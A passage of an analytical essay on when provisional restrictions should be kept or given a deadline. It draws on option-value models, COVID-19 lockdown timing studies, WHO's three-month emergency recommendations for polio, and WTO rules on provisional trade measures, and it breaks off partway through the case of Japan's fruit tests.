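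A government that expects to learn more about a threat can have reason to start with a lighter restriction. In *Pandemic economics*, Gollier (2020) models a government that wants to eliminate COVID-19 at the lowest economic cost and will learn within weeks what the reproduction number, R, would be without a lockdown. If R is certain to be 1.5 without a lockdown and 0.5 under a full one, the best policy is to confine 70.7% of people until the virus is gone. If R without a lockdown is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the government should begin by confining 66.2% and adjust later. Gollier says he cannot fully explain why uncertainty lowers the figure. He proved the result only for small uncertainties, assumed no aversion to risk and left deaths out of the costs. The model also assumes that the government will suppress the virus, so the result is not an argument against having restrictions at all.

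Option value is therefore a stronger argument for restricting at all than for any particular degree of strictness. It is most useful when the choice is close to all or nothing and much of the harm would happen before the severity of the threat was known.

### Waiting with no fixed end

In the worked example, the loss from the restriction is never more than 12, because the restriction ends after two periods. A real restriction may last for as long as the question remains unresolved.

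Let c be the cost of the restriction per period, q the chance that the answer arrives in any given period, p the chance that the threat is severe and L the loss if it is severe and unrestricted. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore discounting and any costs after the answer. The expected wait, N, satisfies N = 1 + (1 − q)N: the government pays for one period and, if no answer comes, is back where it started. So N = 1/q, and the expected cost of holding is c/q. Holding pays as long as

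c/q < pL

With c at 6 and pL at 10, q has to exceed 0.6. This threshold is higher than the 0.37 in the two-period example, mainly because the total cost is no longer capped at 12. A lighter restriction can last much longer. If it costs 1 a month, holding it is worthwhile when the expected wait is under ten months.

Suppose six months pass without an answer. If the monthly chance of an answer is still q, the expected remaining wait is still 1/q months. The government cannot recover the losses from those six months, whatever it does next. Every term in the comparison is the same as on the first day, so a government that was right to impose the restriction should keep it, and there is no reason in the model for a deadline.

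A deadline would do harm. Suppose a restriction causes a loss of 1 a month, there is a 20% chance of an answer each month, and lifting the restriction before the answer arrives causes an expected loss of 10. Holding until the answer arrives leads to an average loss of 5. A six-month limit would raise the average to 6.3, because there is a 26% chance that the restriction would expire with the question still open.

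This result is uncomfortable because many people feel that a restriction becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts. They are often right, but the reason must be something other than the time that has passed.

### When a deadline helps

Another month of restriction costs c and has a chance q of sparing people the expected loss, pL, from lifting the restriction before the evidence is in. The extra month is worthwhile while c is less than q × pL. A deadline helps if c is likely to rise above q × pL at a foreseeable time, or if the government can't be relied on to lift the restriction when that happens.

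The chance of getting an answer often falls over time, because researchers do the easy studies first, and a question still open after a year may be one they cannot settle. Suppose, in the example just given, that the monthly chance drops from 20% to 5% after six months. Each further month of restriction then loses 1 and saves only 0.5 on average. Measured from the start, the average total loss is 8.9 if the restriction stays until the answer comes and 6.3 if it expires after six months. The deadline therefore saves 2.6, whereas it added 1.3 to the loss when the chance was constant.

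The restriction may also become more expensive over time. A shop can survive a month without customers on its savings, but perhaps not a year. If the chance of an answer stays at 20%, while the monthly cost starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 each month, the cost reaches the limit of 2 in the eleventh month. After that the restriction should end, even if there is still no answer. A government that knows how fast the costs are rising can announce the end date in advance.

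Going months without an answer can itself be evidence that a threat is mild. Suppose researchers would have a 50% chance each month of recognising a severe threat but only a 20% chance of recognising a mild one, because severe harm is easier to see. If the chance that the threat is severe starts at 10%, it falls to under 2% after four months without an answer. A fifth month of restriction would cause a loss of 1 and prevent an expected loss of about 0.8, so it is time to lift the restriction. This reasoning works only if the harm would still be visible under the restriction. A lockdown, for example, may prevent the deaths that would have shown the threat was severe.

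The last reason for a deadline is that the government may not lift the restriction even after the threat proves mild. Let t be the probability that it does. The cost of restricting in the two-period example becomes 12 − 5.4qt, so restricting is better than doing nothing only if qt is above 0.37. A 70% chance of an answer (q) and a 50% chance that the government acts on it (t) give 0.35, which is too low.

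A restriction can be set to end automatically after one period, with legislators overriding the deadline only if the threat has proved severe. The expected loss is then 16 − 9.4q, where q is the chance of getting an answer about the threat, whether or not ministers are willing to lift restrictions. At q = 0.9 that is 7.5. An open-ended restriction has an expected loss of 7.1 if ministers are certain to lift it when they should, but 9.6 if the chance is only even. The deadline is better unless that chance is above about 92%. When an answer is less likely, the deadline is less attractive, because it more often expires while the danger is unresolved. At q = 0.5 its expected loss is 11.3, which is worse than not restricting at all.

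The economist Charles Sims treats political inflexibility as a form of irreversibility. Together with sunk costs, it is a reason for weaker environmental policies than would otherwise be best, and he reports that this effect is often larger than the opposite effect of irreversible environmental damage. Distrust of decision-makers can also be a reason to restrict. Gollier and colleagues suggest in closing that the precautionary principle may be a safeguard against opportunistic decision-makers whom society cannot monitor well. A minister who hopes to be out of office before the harm appears will restrict too little, and a time limit on restrictions does not change that incentive.

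### What counts as reversible

Few restrictions stop causing losses on the day they end, although the examples so far assume that they do. Sunstein points out that any loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Somebody who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. He suggests that irreversibility may be a continuum, based on how hard it would be to restore what was lost. A week's delay to a building project is near one end, while a death, the extinction of a species and the release of an AI model's open weights, which nobody can recall, are at the other.

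A permanent loss calls for special care only if it is also large. Sunstein gives the example of a wisdom tooth, which never grows back but which few people miss.

School closures belong in the middle of the continuum. A government can reopen a school in a day, but reopening does not restore the missed lessons. Children can make up some of them if schools provide extra teaching, which costs money and takes time from something else. The children will also be older by then, and their friendships and habits of attendance may not recover at the same pace as their arithmetic.

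The two-period example can include such a loss. Suppose each period of closure causes a loss of 6 while it lasts and leaves lasting damage of s. Closing, and reopening if the threat proves mild, then causes a loss of 1.1 × (6 + s), which is less than the 10 for doing nothing only if s is below about 3.1. If the lasting damage is more than about half the immediate loss, closing schools is the worse choice even when an answer is certain to arrive after one period. Lasting damage probably also grows faster than the length of the closure, as children fall too far behind to follow the next year's lessons, and this rising loss justifies a deadline.

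The irreversible costs of a restriction have to be weighed against irreversible harm from the threat. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) models both, using a pollutant that decays slowly and a policy that stops its emissions. The policy costs $2 billion and has expected benefits of $2.5 billion, so under a conventional analysis the government would adopt it at once. But in ten years the government will learn whether the pollution is more or less harmful than it now expects. If it cannot recover any of the $2 billion, waiting is worth $87 million more than adopting the policy now.

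Small changes reverse that verdict. When Pindyck halved the rate at which the pollutant decays, from 2% to 1% a year, the damage lasted longer and acting at once was better by $162 million. Acting at once was also better, by $98 million, when he kept the original decay rate but let the government recover 90% of the cost by cancelling the policy. It breaks even when about 75% of the cost is recoverable, so in this example most of the cost, though not all, must be recoverable before "act, then learn" becomes the right advice.

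When Pindyck increased the uncertainty by spreading the two possible levels of harm further apart, without changing their average, the government's advantage from waiting rose to $506 million. He calls this a "good news principle", because the value of waiting depends only on the case in which the pollution proves less harmful and the government is glad not to have spent the money. Similarly, the option value of 5.4 in the worked example comes from the 90% chance of saving 6 in the second period. If a severe threat did 1,000 units of damage instead of 100, the case for restricting would be stronger because inaction would be worse, but the option value would be the same.

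Research on plant pests and diseases similarly distinguishes measures that a regulator can reverse from those it cannot. Dangerfield, Whalley and colleagues (2017), in *What a Difference a Stochastic Process Makes*, report a result by Sims and Finnoff that partly reversible controls, such as trade bans, should always start as soon as possible. Ndeffo Mbah, Forster and colleagues (2010), in *Economically optimal timing for crop disease control under uncertainty*, found that when the cost of a treatment cannot be recovered after spraying, a regulator should wait until the expected benefit exceeds the cost by a margin, though a fast-spreading disease can call for early treatment.

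Many of these models let an infection grow without limit, although a forest has a finite number of trees. Dangerfield and colleagues showed that this assumption overstates the value of keeping the treatment in reserve, so a regulator who relies on them treats too late, or never when the disease spreads fast or its course is very uncertain. Deciding how long to wait therefore requires a realistic model of spread, which is often unavailable in the first weeks.

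Denmark used a reversible and an irreversible measure against the same threat. In November 2020 the government announced that it would have all the country's farmed mink killed, at least 15 million animals. The coronavirus was spreading through the farms, and a mutated strain had passed from mink to people in North Jutland. Early laboratory results suggested that antibodies might work less well against this strain, which raised the fear that vaccines would also be less effective. The government also restricted movement and closed many public places in seven North Jutland municipalities.

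About two weeks later the health ministry announced that the strain had very probably died out, because nobody had found a new human case since September. The government lifted the local restrictions early, but by then farmers had killed most of the mink. Compensation could replace the farmers' income but not the herds, which had included healthy breeding stock, and a ban on mink farming until the end of 2022 left few farmers able to start again.

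This does not prove that the cull was a mistake. Infected farms could have produced other dangerous strains, and the government feared for vaccines that whole populations would soon depend on. But an irreversible measure has to pass a stricter test than a lockdown. In the two-period example, a cull that cost 9 and removed the danger for good would beat doing nothing, which cost 10. If an answer was certain after one period, the cull would still lose to a restriction that the government could lift, which cost 6.6. The cull becomes the better choice only if the chance of an answer is below about 56%, and for the mutated strain the evidence came within weeks.

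Sunstein points out that some losses differ in kind, and that people do not value a vanished species, or a child, in the way they value money. The examples above put schooling, income, animals and lives on one scale because they have to add them up. A government that uses such a sum still has to say how many lost school terms it would accept to prevent one death, and option value does not help with that.

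## Ending on a date or holding for a vaccine: what epidemic models show

A government facing a fast epidemic may not have time to wait one period for evidence, as it could in the earlier examples of option value. Modellers estimate that COVID-19 infections in Britain doubled about every three days in March 2020. At that rate, infections grow about 5-fold (2^(7/3)) in a week and 128-fold in three weeks. Because deaths lag infections by roughly three weeks, this week's deaths result from infections that occurred when the epidemic was less than a hundredth of its present size.

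Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that many people could not grasp how quickly small numbers would become very large ones. On 12 March 2020 the country had 590 reported cases and 10 deaths. If cases double every three days, 590 become about 15,000 in two weeks.

Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller (2021), in *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, accept that a government can sometimes do better by learning about a disease before choosing a measure. But they argue that an epidemic as fast as early COVID-19 leaves no time for this until strong restrictions have suppressed transmission.

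### The week before Britain's first lockdown

The British government advised people to keep their distance and isolate on 16 March 2020, and imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summarises the findings of the Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett. She concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, which would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. With earlier restrictions, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. She rejected the criticism that the governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March, because by then they had no acceptable alternative.

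The figure of 23,000 matches an estimate by Knock, Whittles and colleagues at Imperial College London in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (2021). They fitted a model to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and blood surveys, then changed the lockdown date in the model.

| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths in England by 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
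|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| 23 March (actual) | 48,600 | – |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

A week's delay multiplies deaths by about 1.9 or 2.7 in this table, not by five. One likely reason is that people had begun to take precautions before 23 March. Another is that infections in care homes kept rising for a time during the lockdown.

The end date mattered much less than the start date, because an extra week at the start interrupts exponential growth, whereas by the end the epidemic is already small. Knock and colleagues estimated that lifting the lockdown two weeks sooner would have added 9,400 deaths by 2 December, though the range includes zero, and that lifting it two weeks later would have prevented 8,300.

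A separate study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, produced a larger estimate of 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June if voluntary distancing and the lockdown had both begun a week earlier. It also estimated that full lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69. If that is right, the week of delay led to more deaths and about five extra weeks of restrictions.

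Critics first objected to how the Inquiry had presented the number. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson's complaint that the Inquiry had treated speculative modelling as settled fact. In a letter to the statistics regulator, Connah (2026) accepted on the Inquiry's behalf that the word "established" in the executive summary was too definitive, but pointed out that the main report uses "estimated" and "could have", and that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model.

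Other critics doubt the effect itself. UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3% on average. That average covers lockdowns that began at many stages of an epidemic, so it is weak evidence about the effect of one extra week during rapid growth.

The dates of the peak raise a harder problem. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, note that deaths and intensive-care occupancy had both peaked by 10 April, earlier than policymakers expected. That was only 18 days after the lockdown began, so infections may have stopped growing slightly before it. Knock and colleagues' calculation in effect shifts the fall in transmission a week earlier. If voluntary caution and the advice of 16 March caused part of that fall, an earlier order might have saved fewer lives than they estimated. There is still a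 case for acting a week earlier, but the figure of 23,000 is much less certain.

### Why infections return when a measure ends

The standard epidemic model divides people into those who are susceptible, those who are infectious, and those who have recovered and are immune. Modellers call it the SIR model, after susceptible, infectious and recovered. At any moment the reproduction number is

R = R₀ × S × (1 − c)

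where R₀ is its value at the start, S is the share of people still susceptible and c is the fraction by which restrictions cut transmission. When a restriction ends, c goes back to zero. Whether infections then grow depends on S, unless something else has changed.

Suppose an epidemic has an R₀ of 2.8 and doubles every three days. When 2% of people have been infected, the government imposes a lockdown that cuts transmission by 80%. R falls to 2.8 × 0.98 × 0.2, or about 0.55, and infections halve every 12 days. After 48 days, infections are at a sixteenth of their level when the lockdown began, and the government lifts it on schedule.

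By this time about 3.5% of people have been infected, so R returns to 2.8 × 0.965, or 2.7. Infections double four times in about 13 days, which brings them back to their level at the start of the lockdown. The epidemic then continues almost as it would have two months earlier. To prevent this, whatever replaces the lockdown has to cut transmission by at least 63%, since 2.7 × 0.37 is about 1.

Better treatment would reduce deaths among the infected but would not stop the rebound. Contact tracing might stop it, because tracers who could not keep up with the earlier epidemic may manage with a sixteenth as many cases. Di Lauro and colleagues therefore see a use for a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown that cuts infections to a level tracers can handle. They warn that the government may need repeated circuit-breakers if tracing does not improve in the meantime.

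Even a large first wave leaves most people susceptible. Knock and colleagues estimated that by early December 2020 the virus had infected 7.6% of people in the South West of England and 22.3% in London. Multiplying their R₀ of 2.8 by the share of people not yet infected gives an R without restrictions of about 2.6 in the South West and 2.2 in London. But this much immunity can still bring R below 1 when other measures have brought it close. Knock and colleagues estimated that R was 0.88 during England's second lockdown, when schools stayed open, and would have been 1.05 without the immunity from the first wave.

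The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* criticises all four British governments for entering the first lockdown with no strategy for leaving it. England lifted most restrictions on 4 July 2020, despite advice that this was high-risk, and by mid-August R was above 1 in every region.

### What a measure with an end date can achieve

A temporary measure can delay infections, lower the peak or reduce the total number of people infected. Di Lauro and colleagues used the SIR model to work out when a government should start a measure that it can use only once and cannot extend. The best time depends on which of these three effects the government wants most.

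A temporary measure meant to delay infections should start at the first sign of spread, but the later epidemic is then almost as large as it would have been without the measure. In 2009 many schools outside Mexico closed after their first case of pandemic influenza, and nearly all the pupils were still susceptible when they reopened. The closures did little except give the authorities time to prepare. The British summer holidays, which came later in the pandemic when more people had been infected, split the epidemic into two smaller peaks and significantly reduced the total number of infections.

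To lower the peak, a government should start a temporary measure when the epidemic is well established but still well short of the peak it would reach without intervention. Enough people then become immune to weaken the rebound when the measure ends. At the best starting time, the peaks before and after the measure are equally high. If the measure starts earlier, the second peak is higher than the first, and if it starts later, the first is higher.

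To reduce total infections, the measure should start later still. When R₀ is 2.5, infections begin to fall once 60% of people are immune, but so many people are infectious at that point that an unrestricted epidemic goes on to infect about 89%. A strong measure near the peak prevents much of this overshoot. In Di Lauro and colleagues' example, a measure that cuts transmission by 80% for twice the length of a typical infection prevents the most infections if it starts when about 60% of people have been infected.

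That would be a terrible policy against a disease like COVID-19. In a country of 60 million, the infections allowed before the measure began would cause about 360,000 deaths, assuming the infection fatality ratio of 1% that Knock and colleagues estimated for the start of England's first wave. Di Lauro and colleagues recommend holding the measure in reserve only if no better treatment or other measure is likely to emerge and the aim is not to eliminate the disease. They also assume that information is perfect, that people mix evenly and that behaviour changes as soon as the rules do.

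Simulations of 100 populations, each made up of nine loosely connected communities, relaxed the assumption of even mixing. Timing the measure separately in each community worked better than starting everywhere at once, because a national start date comes too late for some places and too early for others. In one population, separate timing cut the share of people infected from 75% to 63%.

### How much a mistimed start costs

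The best starting time falls when infections are growing fast, so a small error in the date greatly changes the size of the epidemic. In *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020) proved that the best possible measure of a fixed length first holds R at exactly 1, so that infections stay level while immunity builds up, and then stops transmission completely. No government could do this, but Morris and colleagues found that a constant restriction of the right strictness does almost as well.

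With an R₀ of 3, an infectious period of 14 days and a measure lasting 28 days, good timing cuts the peak from about 30% of the population infected at once to under 15%. If the measure starts a week late, the peak is barely lower than with no measure. Starting a week early is also a mistake, because a large second wave follows, but that wave is slower and smaller than the one after a late start. It also comes later, so the government still has time to correct its mistake before the peak, and by then hospitals may have more beds and doctors may know more.

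Morris and colleagues suggest adding a weak restriction for the whole epidemic. In their model it cuts transmission by 25%, lowering R₀ from 3 to 2.25. Early in the epidemic, infections then grow by a factor of about 1.9 instead of 2.7 for each week the lockdown is delayed. The restriction adds little to a perfectly timed lockdown, but it greatly reduces the damage from a late one.

In *Optimizing time-limited non-pharmaceutical interventions for COVID-19 outbreak control*, Morgan, Woolhouse and colleagues (2021) tested five shapes of temporary restriction on a simulated British epidemic. Some began or ended abruptly, others tightened or eased gradually, and one switched on and off. The researchers assumed an R₀ of 2.8, a doubling time of three days, and milder measures that had already cut transmission by 30%. At their strictest, the temporary restrictions cut the remaining transmission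 by 60%.

With the standard settings, the best lockdown tightened gradually for 12 weeks and then eased gradually for 12 more. It lowered the peak from 14.6% of the population to 7.6%, and the total infected from 78.6% to 49.3%. Lengthening a constant lockdown that ended abruptly delayed the wave but hardly changed its peak.

If a restriction's start and length are fixed, one of intermediate strength works best, and a stricter lockdown could produce a higher peak than a moderate one. For a constant 12-week restriction, the lowest peak came from an extra cut in transmission of about 28%. The epidemic then continued slowly, so more people were immune when the restriction ended than after an extra cut of 60%. Hollingsworth, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Mitigation Strategies for Pandemic Influenza A*, had found a similar result for total infections when they examined the 12-week maximum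 in American pandemic plans.

This is poor advice for a government that does not know R₀. Morgan and colleagues sent their first results to British government advisers in late February and early March 2020, using an R₀ of 2. By that summer they had raised it to 2.8. At an R₀ of 2, 50% of people must be immune before infections fall, and at 2.8 the share is 64%, so a restriction tuned to the first value would have been wrong for the second. They also found that a constant restriction that is too strict is better than one that is too weak. When they allowed two restrictions in succession, the second could sometimes make up for a first that came too early, but never for one that came too late.

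All these models measure infections but not the harm the restrictions cause, and they take the end date as given. To compare keeping a restriction with ending it, a model has to include that harm and the possibility that something, such as a vaccine, will arrive and make keeping it worthwhile.

### Holding for a vaccine

*When should lockdown be implemented?* (Doyle, Cumming and colleagues, 2024) models an invented disease with an R₀ of 3 in a population of one million. The government can choose from three levels of control. "Inaction" leaves transmission unchanged, "partial lockdown" cuts it by 40% and "lockdown" cuts it by 70%. While nearly everyone is susceptible, these levels give an R of 3, 1.8 and 0.9 respectively, so infections fall only under a full lockdown, and they fall slowly.

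The government moves between levels according to the number of people in hospital. Doyle and colleagues compared four strategies, which differ only in the numbers that trigger each move.

| Strategy | Start partial lockdown | Start lockdown | Ease to partial lockdown | End all restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious easing | 100 | 500 | 150 | 50 |
| Suppression | 100 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Slow control | 200 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
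| Rapid control | 300 | 450 | 350 | 200 |

Changes to restrictions take effect after three days. The government must keep each level for at least two weeks before tightening it and three weeks before relaxing it. Easing also depends on evidence, since the government never relaxes restrictions while hospital numbers are rising.

Doyle and colleagues followed each strategy for up to 1,080 days (about three years). Without a vaccine, suppression kept the number of hospital patients lowest but never lifted all restrictions, switching constantly between lockdown and partial lockdown. Rapid control needed four lockdowns but allowed the longest periods without restrictions. Cautious easing needed only one lockdown, after a high first peak of 1,052 patients. That peak was acceptable with 1,250 hospital beds but not with 1,000.

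Each strategy's score is the sum of hospital admissions and the cost of restrictions, weighted by how much the government cares about each, plus a heavy penalty for running out of beds. The daily cost of a restriction rises with the square of the cut in transmission. Lockdown cuts transmission by 70% and partial lockdown by 40%, so a day of lockdown costs about three times as much as a day of partial lockdown (0.7² ÷ 0.4²).

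The vaccine could arrive on any of 18 dates between day 60 and day 1,080, and could protect anywhere from none to all of the population, depending on how many people take it and how well it works. Doyle and colleagues combined these possibilities into four outlooks, with an average arrival on day 420 or day 720 and average protection of 25% or 75%.

Suppression was most likely to be the best strategy when the government cared most about preventing illness and a good vaccine came early. The vaccine matters because the people whom suppression protects remain susceptible until they are vaccinated. If the vaccine protects 75% of the population, R without restrictions falls from 3 to 0.75, so the government can lift all restrictions and most of the postponed infections never happen. If it protects only 25%, R is still 2.25, and lifting the restrictions causes a large wave.

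When the vaccine is late, the restrictions remain just as costly but prevent less and less illness. By then, many people have been infected under the lighter strategies, and hospital numbers are as low there as under suppression. But a government that has suppressed the disease cannot easily lift its restrictions, because its population has little immunity and the rebound would be severe. Doyle and colleagues found that the cost of suppression became overwhelming in these cases.

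Whether suppression is better than a lighter strategy can depend on when a vaccine arrives, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose suppression does 1 unit more harm a month than the lighter strategy, but prevents 18 units of harm from illness if a good vaccine eventually comes. Suppression is better by 4 units if the vaccine takes 14 months (about day 420), and worse by 6 if it takes 24 months (day 720). If the vaccine is equally likely to take 4 months or 24, the average wait is still 14 months and the average gain is still 4, but the actual result is either a gain of 14 or a loss of 6.

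In Doyle and colleagues' results, suppression generally had the widest range of costs. When an early, effective vaccine was expected and illness was given a middling weight, suppression was the best choice for a government seeking the lowest average cost, but it did less well for one seeking to limit the cost in a bad case. Here, caution about costs gives a government a reason to restrict less, although people usually think of restricting more as the cautious choice.

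The model leaves out voluntary precautions, declining compliance and the lasting harm of long restrictions. It also treats R₀ and the disease's severity as known. Doyle and colleagues report that changing the disease's characteristics altered the course of the epidemic but rarely the ranking of the strategies. The thresholds are still only illustrations, so governments should not copy them.

Britain's experience in 2021 fits the main result. In March 2020, nobody could have said whether a vaccine would take one year or five. But Britain approved one that December, so when the Delta variant spread the following spring, its four governments knew what they were waiting for and could track the vaccine rollout week by week. They postponed planned relaxations while more people were vaccinated.

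Di Lauro and colleagues propose that a government about to impose a restriction ask whether it would keep the restriction if, when the time came to lift it, infections were as high as when it began and would rise without it. If not, the restriction is temporary, whatever ministers call it, and they should plan for the rebound. The answer depends partly on severity, since people may tolerate a restriction for a year against a deadly disease but for only a few weeks against a mild one.

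If the answer is no, an end date makes sense when something that can replace the restriction is due by then, such as a tracing service or enough vaccine for the elderly. If nothing is due, the date only determines when the epidemic resumes. Keeping the restriction until a replacement arrives is worthwhile only if that is likely to happen before the added burden outweighs the illness prevented. A government that keeps the restriction therefore needs to forecast the vaccine's arrival as much as the epidemic, and should revise its plan when the vaccine is delayed.

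## Provisional health measures in international law

A government that keeps a restriction until better evidence arrives may stop looking for it. Two bodies of international law address this. Under the International Health Regulations, WHO issues emergency advice that lapses after three months unless WHO renews it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets its members restrict imports on incomplete evidence if they look for more evidence and review the restriction.

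### Temporary and standing recommendations

WHO's member states adopted the current International Health Regulations in 2005, and 196 states are parties to them. The Regulations aim to limit the international spread of disease without needless interference with traffic and trade. *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Nannini and Burci, 2024) compares the two kinds of recommendations on health measures that WHO's Director-General can issue.

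| | Temporary recommendations | Standing recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| When WHO can issue them | After the Director-General declares a "public health emergency of international concern" | For a specific, continuing risk that needs routine or periodic measures, with or without an emergency |
| Who advises | An emergency committee of independent experts | A review committee of independent experts |
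| Duration | Three months, renewable | The Regulations set none |
| Submission to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of member states | Not required | Required |

WHO issued its first standing recommendations in August 2023, three months after ending the emergencies for COVID-19 and mpox. The Regulations did not require an end date, but the Director-General set the COVID-19 recommendations to end in April 2025 and the mpox recommendations in August 2024.

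Both kinds of recommendation are only advice. Governments may adopt stricter measures, and the Regulations provide no way to monitor whether they follow the recommendations. When a temporary recommendation expires, a national travel rule that follows it remains in force until the government lifts it.

Member states amended the Regulations in June 2024. The changes took effect on 19 September 2025 for 182 of the 196 parties, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025). The amendments introduced a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a communicable disease must be spreading widely in several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also require a rapid, coordinated international response. Other amendments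 cover polio reporting and fair access to medical products.

The United States rejected the amendments. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) reports that Canada accepted them and that they took effect there on 19 May 2026. Several states, including the United States, had proposed an intermediate alert for outbreaks that fall short of an emergency, but the new alert level is above the existing emergency level. The amendments kept the three-month term. In October 2025 the polio committee met under the amended Regulations for the first time and recommended another three-month extension.

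### The polio emergency since 2014

The Director-General declared the spread of polio an emergency on 5 May 2014 and asked for a reassessment every three months, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. The emergency continues more than twelve years later. The committee held its 46th meeting on 30 September 2026, and WHO published the resulting statement on 13 November. TravelHealthPro's *Polio*, a British travel health guide, still lists polio as an emergency after that meeting.

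Judging by the meeting numbers, there have been 45 renewals, assuming the first meeting led to the declaration and every later one to an extension. A strict three-month cycle would have produced about 50 by mid-November 2026, so some renewals must have come late. According to WHO's *Statement of the forty fourth meeting of the polio IHR emergency committee* (2026), one three-month extension began on 10 November 2025 and the next on 1 March 2026. The second therefore began almost three weeks after the first expired.

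The next renewal may have come much later. The committee met on 14 May 2026, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The Global Polio Eradication Initiative dates the extension to May, but Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026) dates it to 21 August. August is more likely, since WHO published the committee's statement on 25 August. If so, the recommendations had lapsed nearly twelve weeks before WHO "extended" them. Automatic expiry does little to limit a measure if the authority can renew it after it lapses as though it were still in force.

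Article 15 of the Regulations also bars temporary recommendations from continuing beyond the second World Health Assembly after the Director-General determines that there is an emergency. For the polio emergency, declared in early May 2014, that was the Assembly of May 2015. But with each extension, the Director-General determines again that polio is an emergency. If each new determination resets the limit, as WHO's practice seems to assume, the recommendations can be extended indefinitely.

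Under the recommendations, countries with wild poliovirus, or with certain strains descended from the weakened virus in oral vaccine, should vaccinate residents before international travel and stop those without proof of vaccination from leaving. In most cases, a country can leave the infected list after twelve months without a detection, plus a month for laboratory work, and then spends another twelve months on a watch list. Finland, Ghana and Spain moved from the infected list to the watch list between the October 2025 meeting and the following one. The worldwide emergency has no comparable threshold. It ends when the Director-General, after hearing the committee, decides that polio no longer meets the definition of an emergency.

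The committee has acknowledged the problem of the emergency's length several times. In November 2021, in WHO's *Statement of the Thirtieth Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, it recognised concerns about the "lengthy duration" but found that significant risks remained. In August 2023, CGTN (2023) reported, the committee suggested that WHO consider standing recommendations instead, though it thought ending the emergency then would be too early. It made the suggestion again in December 2023. Its October 2025 statement does not mention the emergency's length, and the decision to continue the emergency was unanimous.

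In August 2023 the committee was working towards stopping wild polio and the main vaccine-derived strain by the end of that year. By May 2026 the target dates had moved to 2026 for wild polio and 2028 for the vaccine-derived strain.

Recent case numbers support the committee's reluctance to declare the danger over. Afghanistan and Pakistan, the only countries where wild polio is still endemic, had 99 cases in 2024 and 52 in 2025. In the assessment behind the August 2026 extension, the count for that year was only four. The committee warned that falling numbers did not prove vaccination was good enough to eradicate the virus. By late October the two countries had reported 49 cases, 42 of them in Afghanistan, according to *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed* (Memish and Ahmed, 2026).

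The committee had reason to distrust a low count. In its statement after the 44th meeting, it noted that nobody had tested Afghan samples since early October 2025. In southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, in north-western Pakistan, vaccinators could not reach about 250,000 children, mainly because of insecurity.

None of this shows that polio has to remain an emergency. Doctors have long known how severe polio is, and the measures remain in place because vaccinating every child is difficult. Standing recommendations suit that kind of task, and WHO could use them to keep its advice on vaccinating travellers, since they may include the same measures as temporary recommendations. An emergency may attract more money and attention, but that is uncertain. In 2026 the committee complained that infected countries had not consistently followed its advice to declare national emergencies.

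A switch would, however, remove the regular review unless the Director-General again chose an end date. The three-monthly meetings also let WHO revise its advice, which matters more in a fast outbreak. The Director-General issued new recommendations, including faster trials of vaccines and treatments, in November 2026 after the third meeting of a separate committee on Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (RTTNews, *WHO Updates Guidelines To Control Ebola Outbreak In DR Congo*, 2026).

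### Provisional measures in trade law

The WTO has no rule that a provisional measure expires after a set period. Its agreement on food safety and animal and plant health normally requires members to base import restrictions on an assessment of the risk, and forbids them to maintain restrictions without sufficient scientific evidence. Article 5.7 allows a provisional measure when the evidence is too thin for that. WTO tribunals read four requirements into it:

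1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the information that is available, including information from international organisations and from other members' measures.
3. The government seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. The government reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

The first two requirements apply when a government adopts the measure. The last two apply while the measure is in force, and they legally require the government to do research and review the measure, but not to find an answer.

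In a dispute over Japan's restrictions on American apples, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that evidence is "insufficient" under Article 5.7 when it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk. Continuing scientific uncertainty does not meet that test. Japan feared fire blight, a disease of fruit trees, but scientists had studied it extensively, so Japan could not rely on Article 5.7.

### Japan's fruit tests

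The first case in which the duty of research was decisive also involved Japan. Japan banned imports of apples, cherries, peaches, walnuts and several other crops to keep out the codling moth, a pest of fruit trees. An exporting country could have the ban lifted by showing that a treatment, typically fumigation combined with cold storage, gave the same protection. It first had to test the treatment on one variety, such as the Granny Smith apple, and then run further tests for each additional variety it wanted to sell.

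The United States challenged the separate tests for each variety. It argued that no evidence showed that variety affected the treatment, and that countries which tested by product had seen no failures. Japan replied that even if the requirement lacked sufficient evidence, it was a valid provisional measure. The United States pointed out that the requirement had taken effect 48 years earlier and "could hardly be called 'provisional'".

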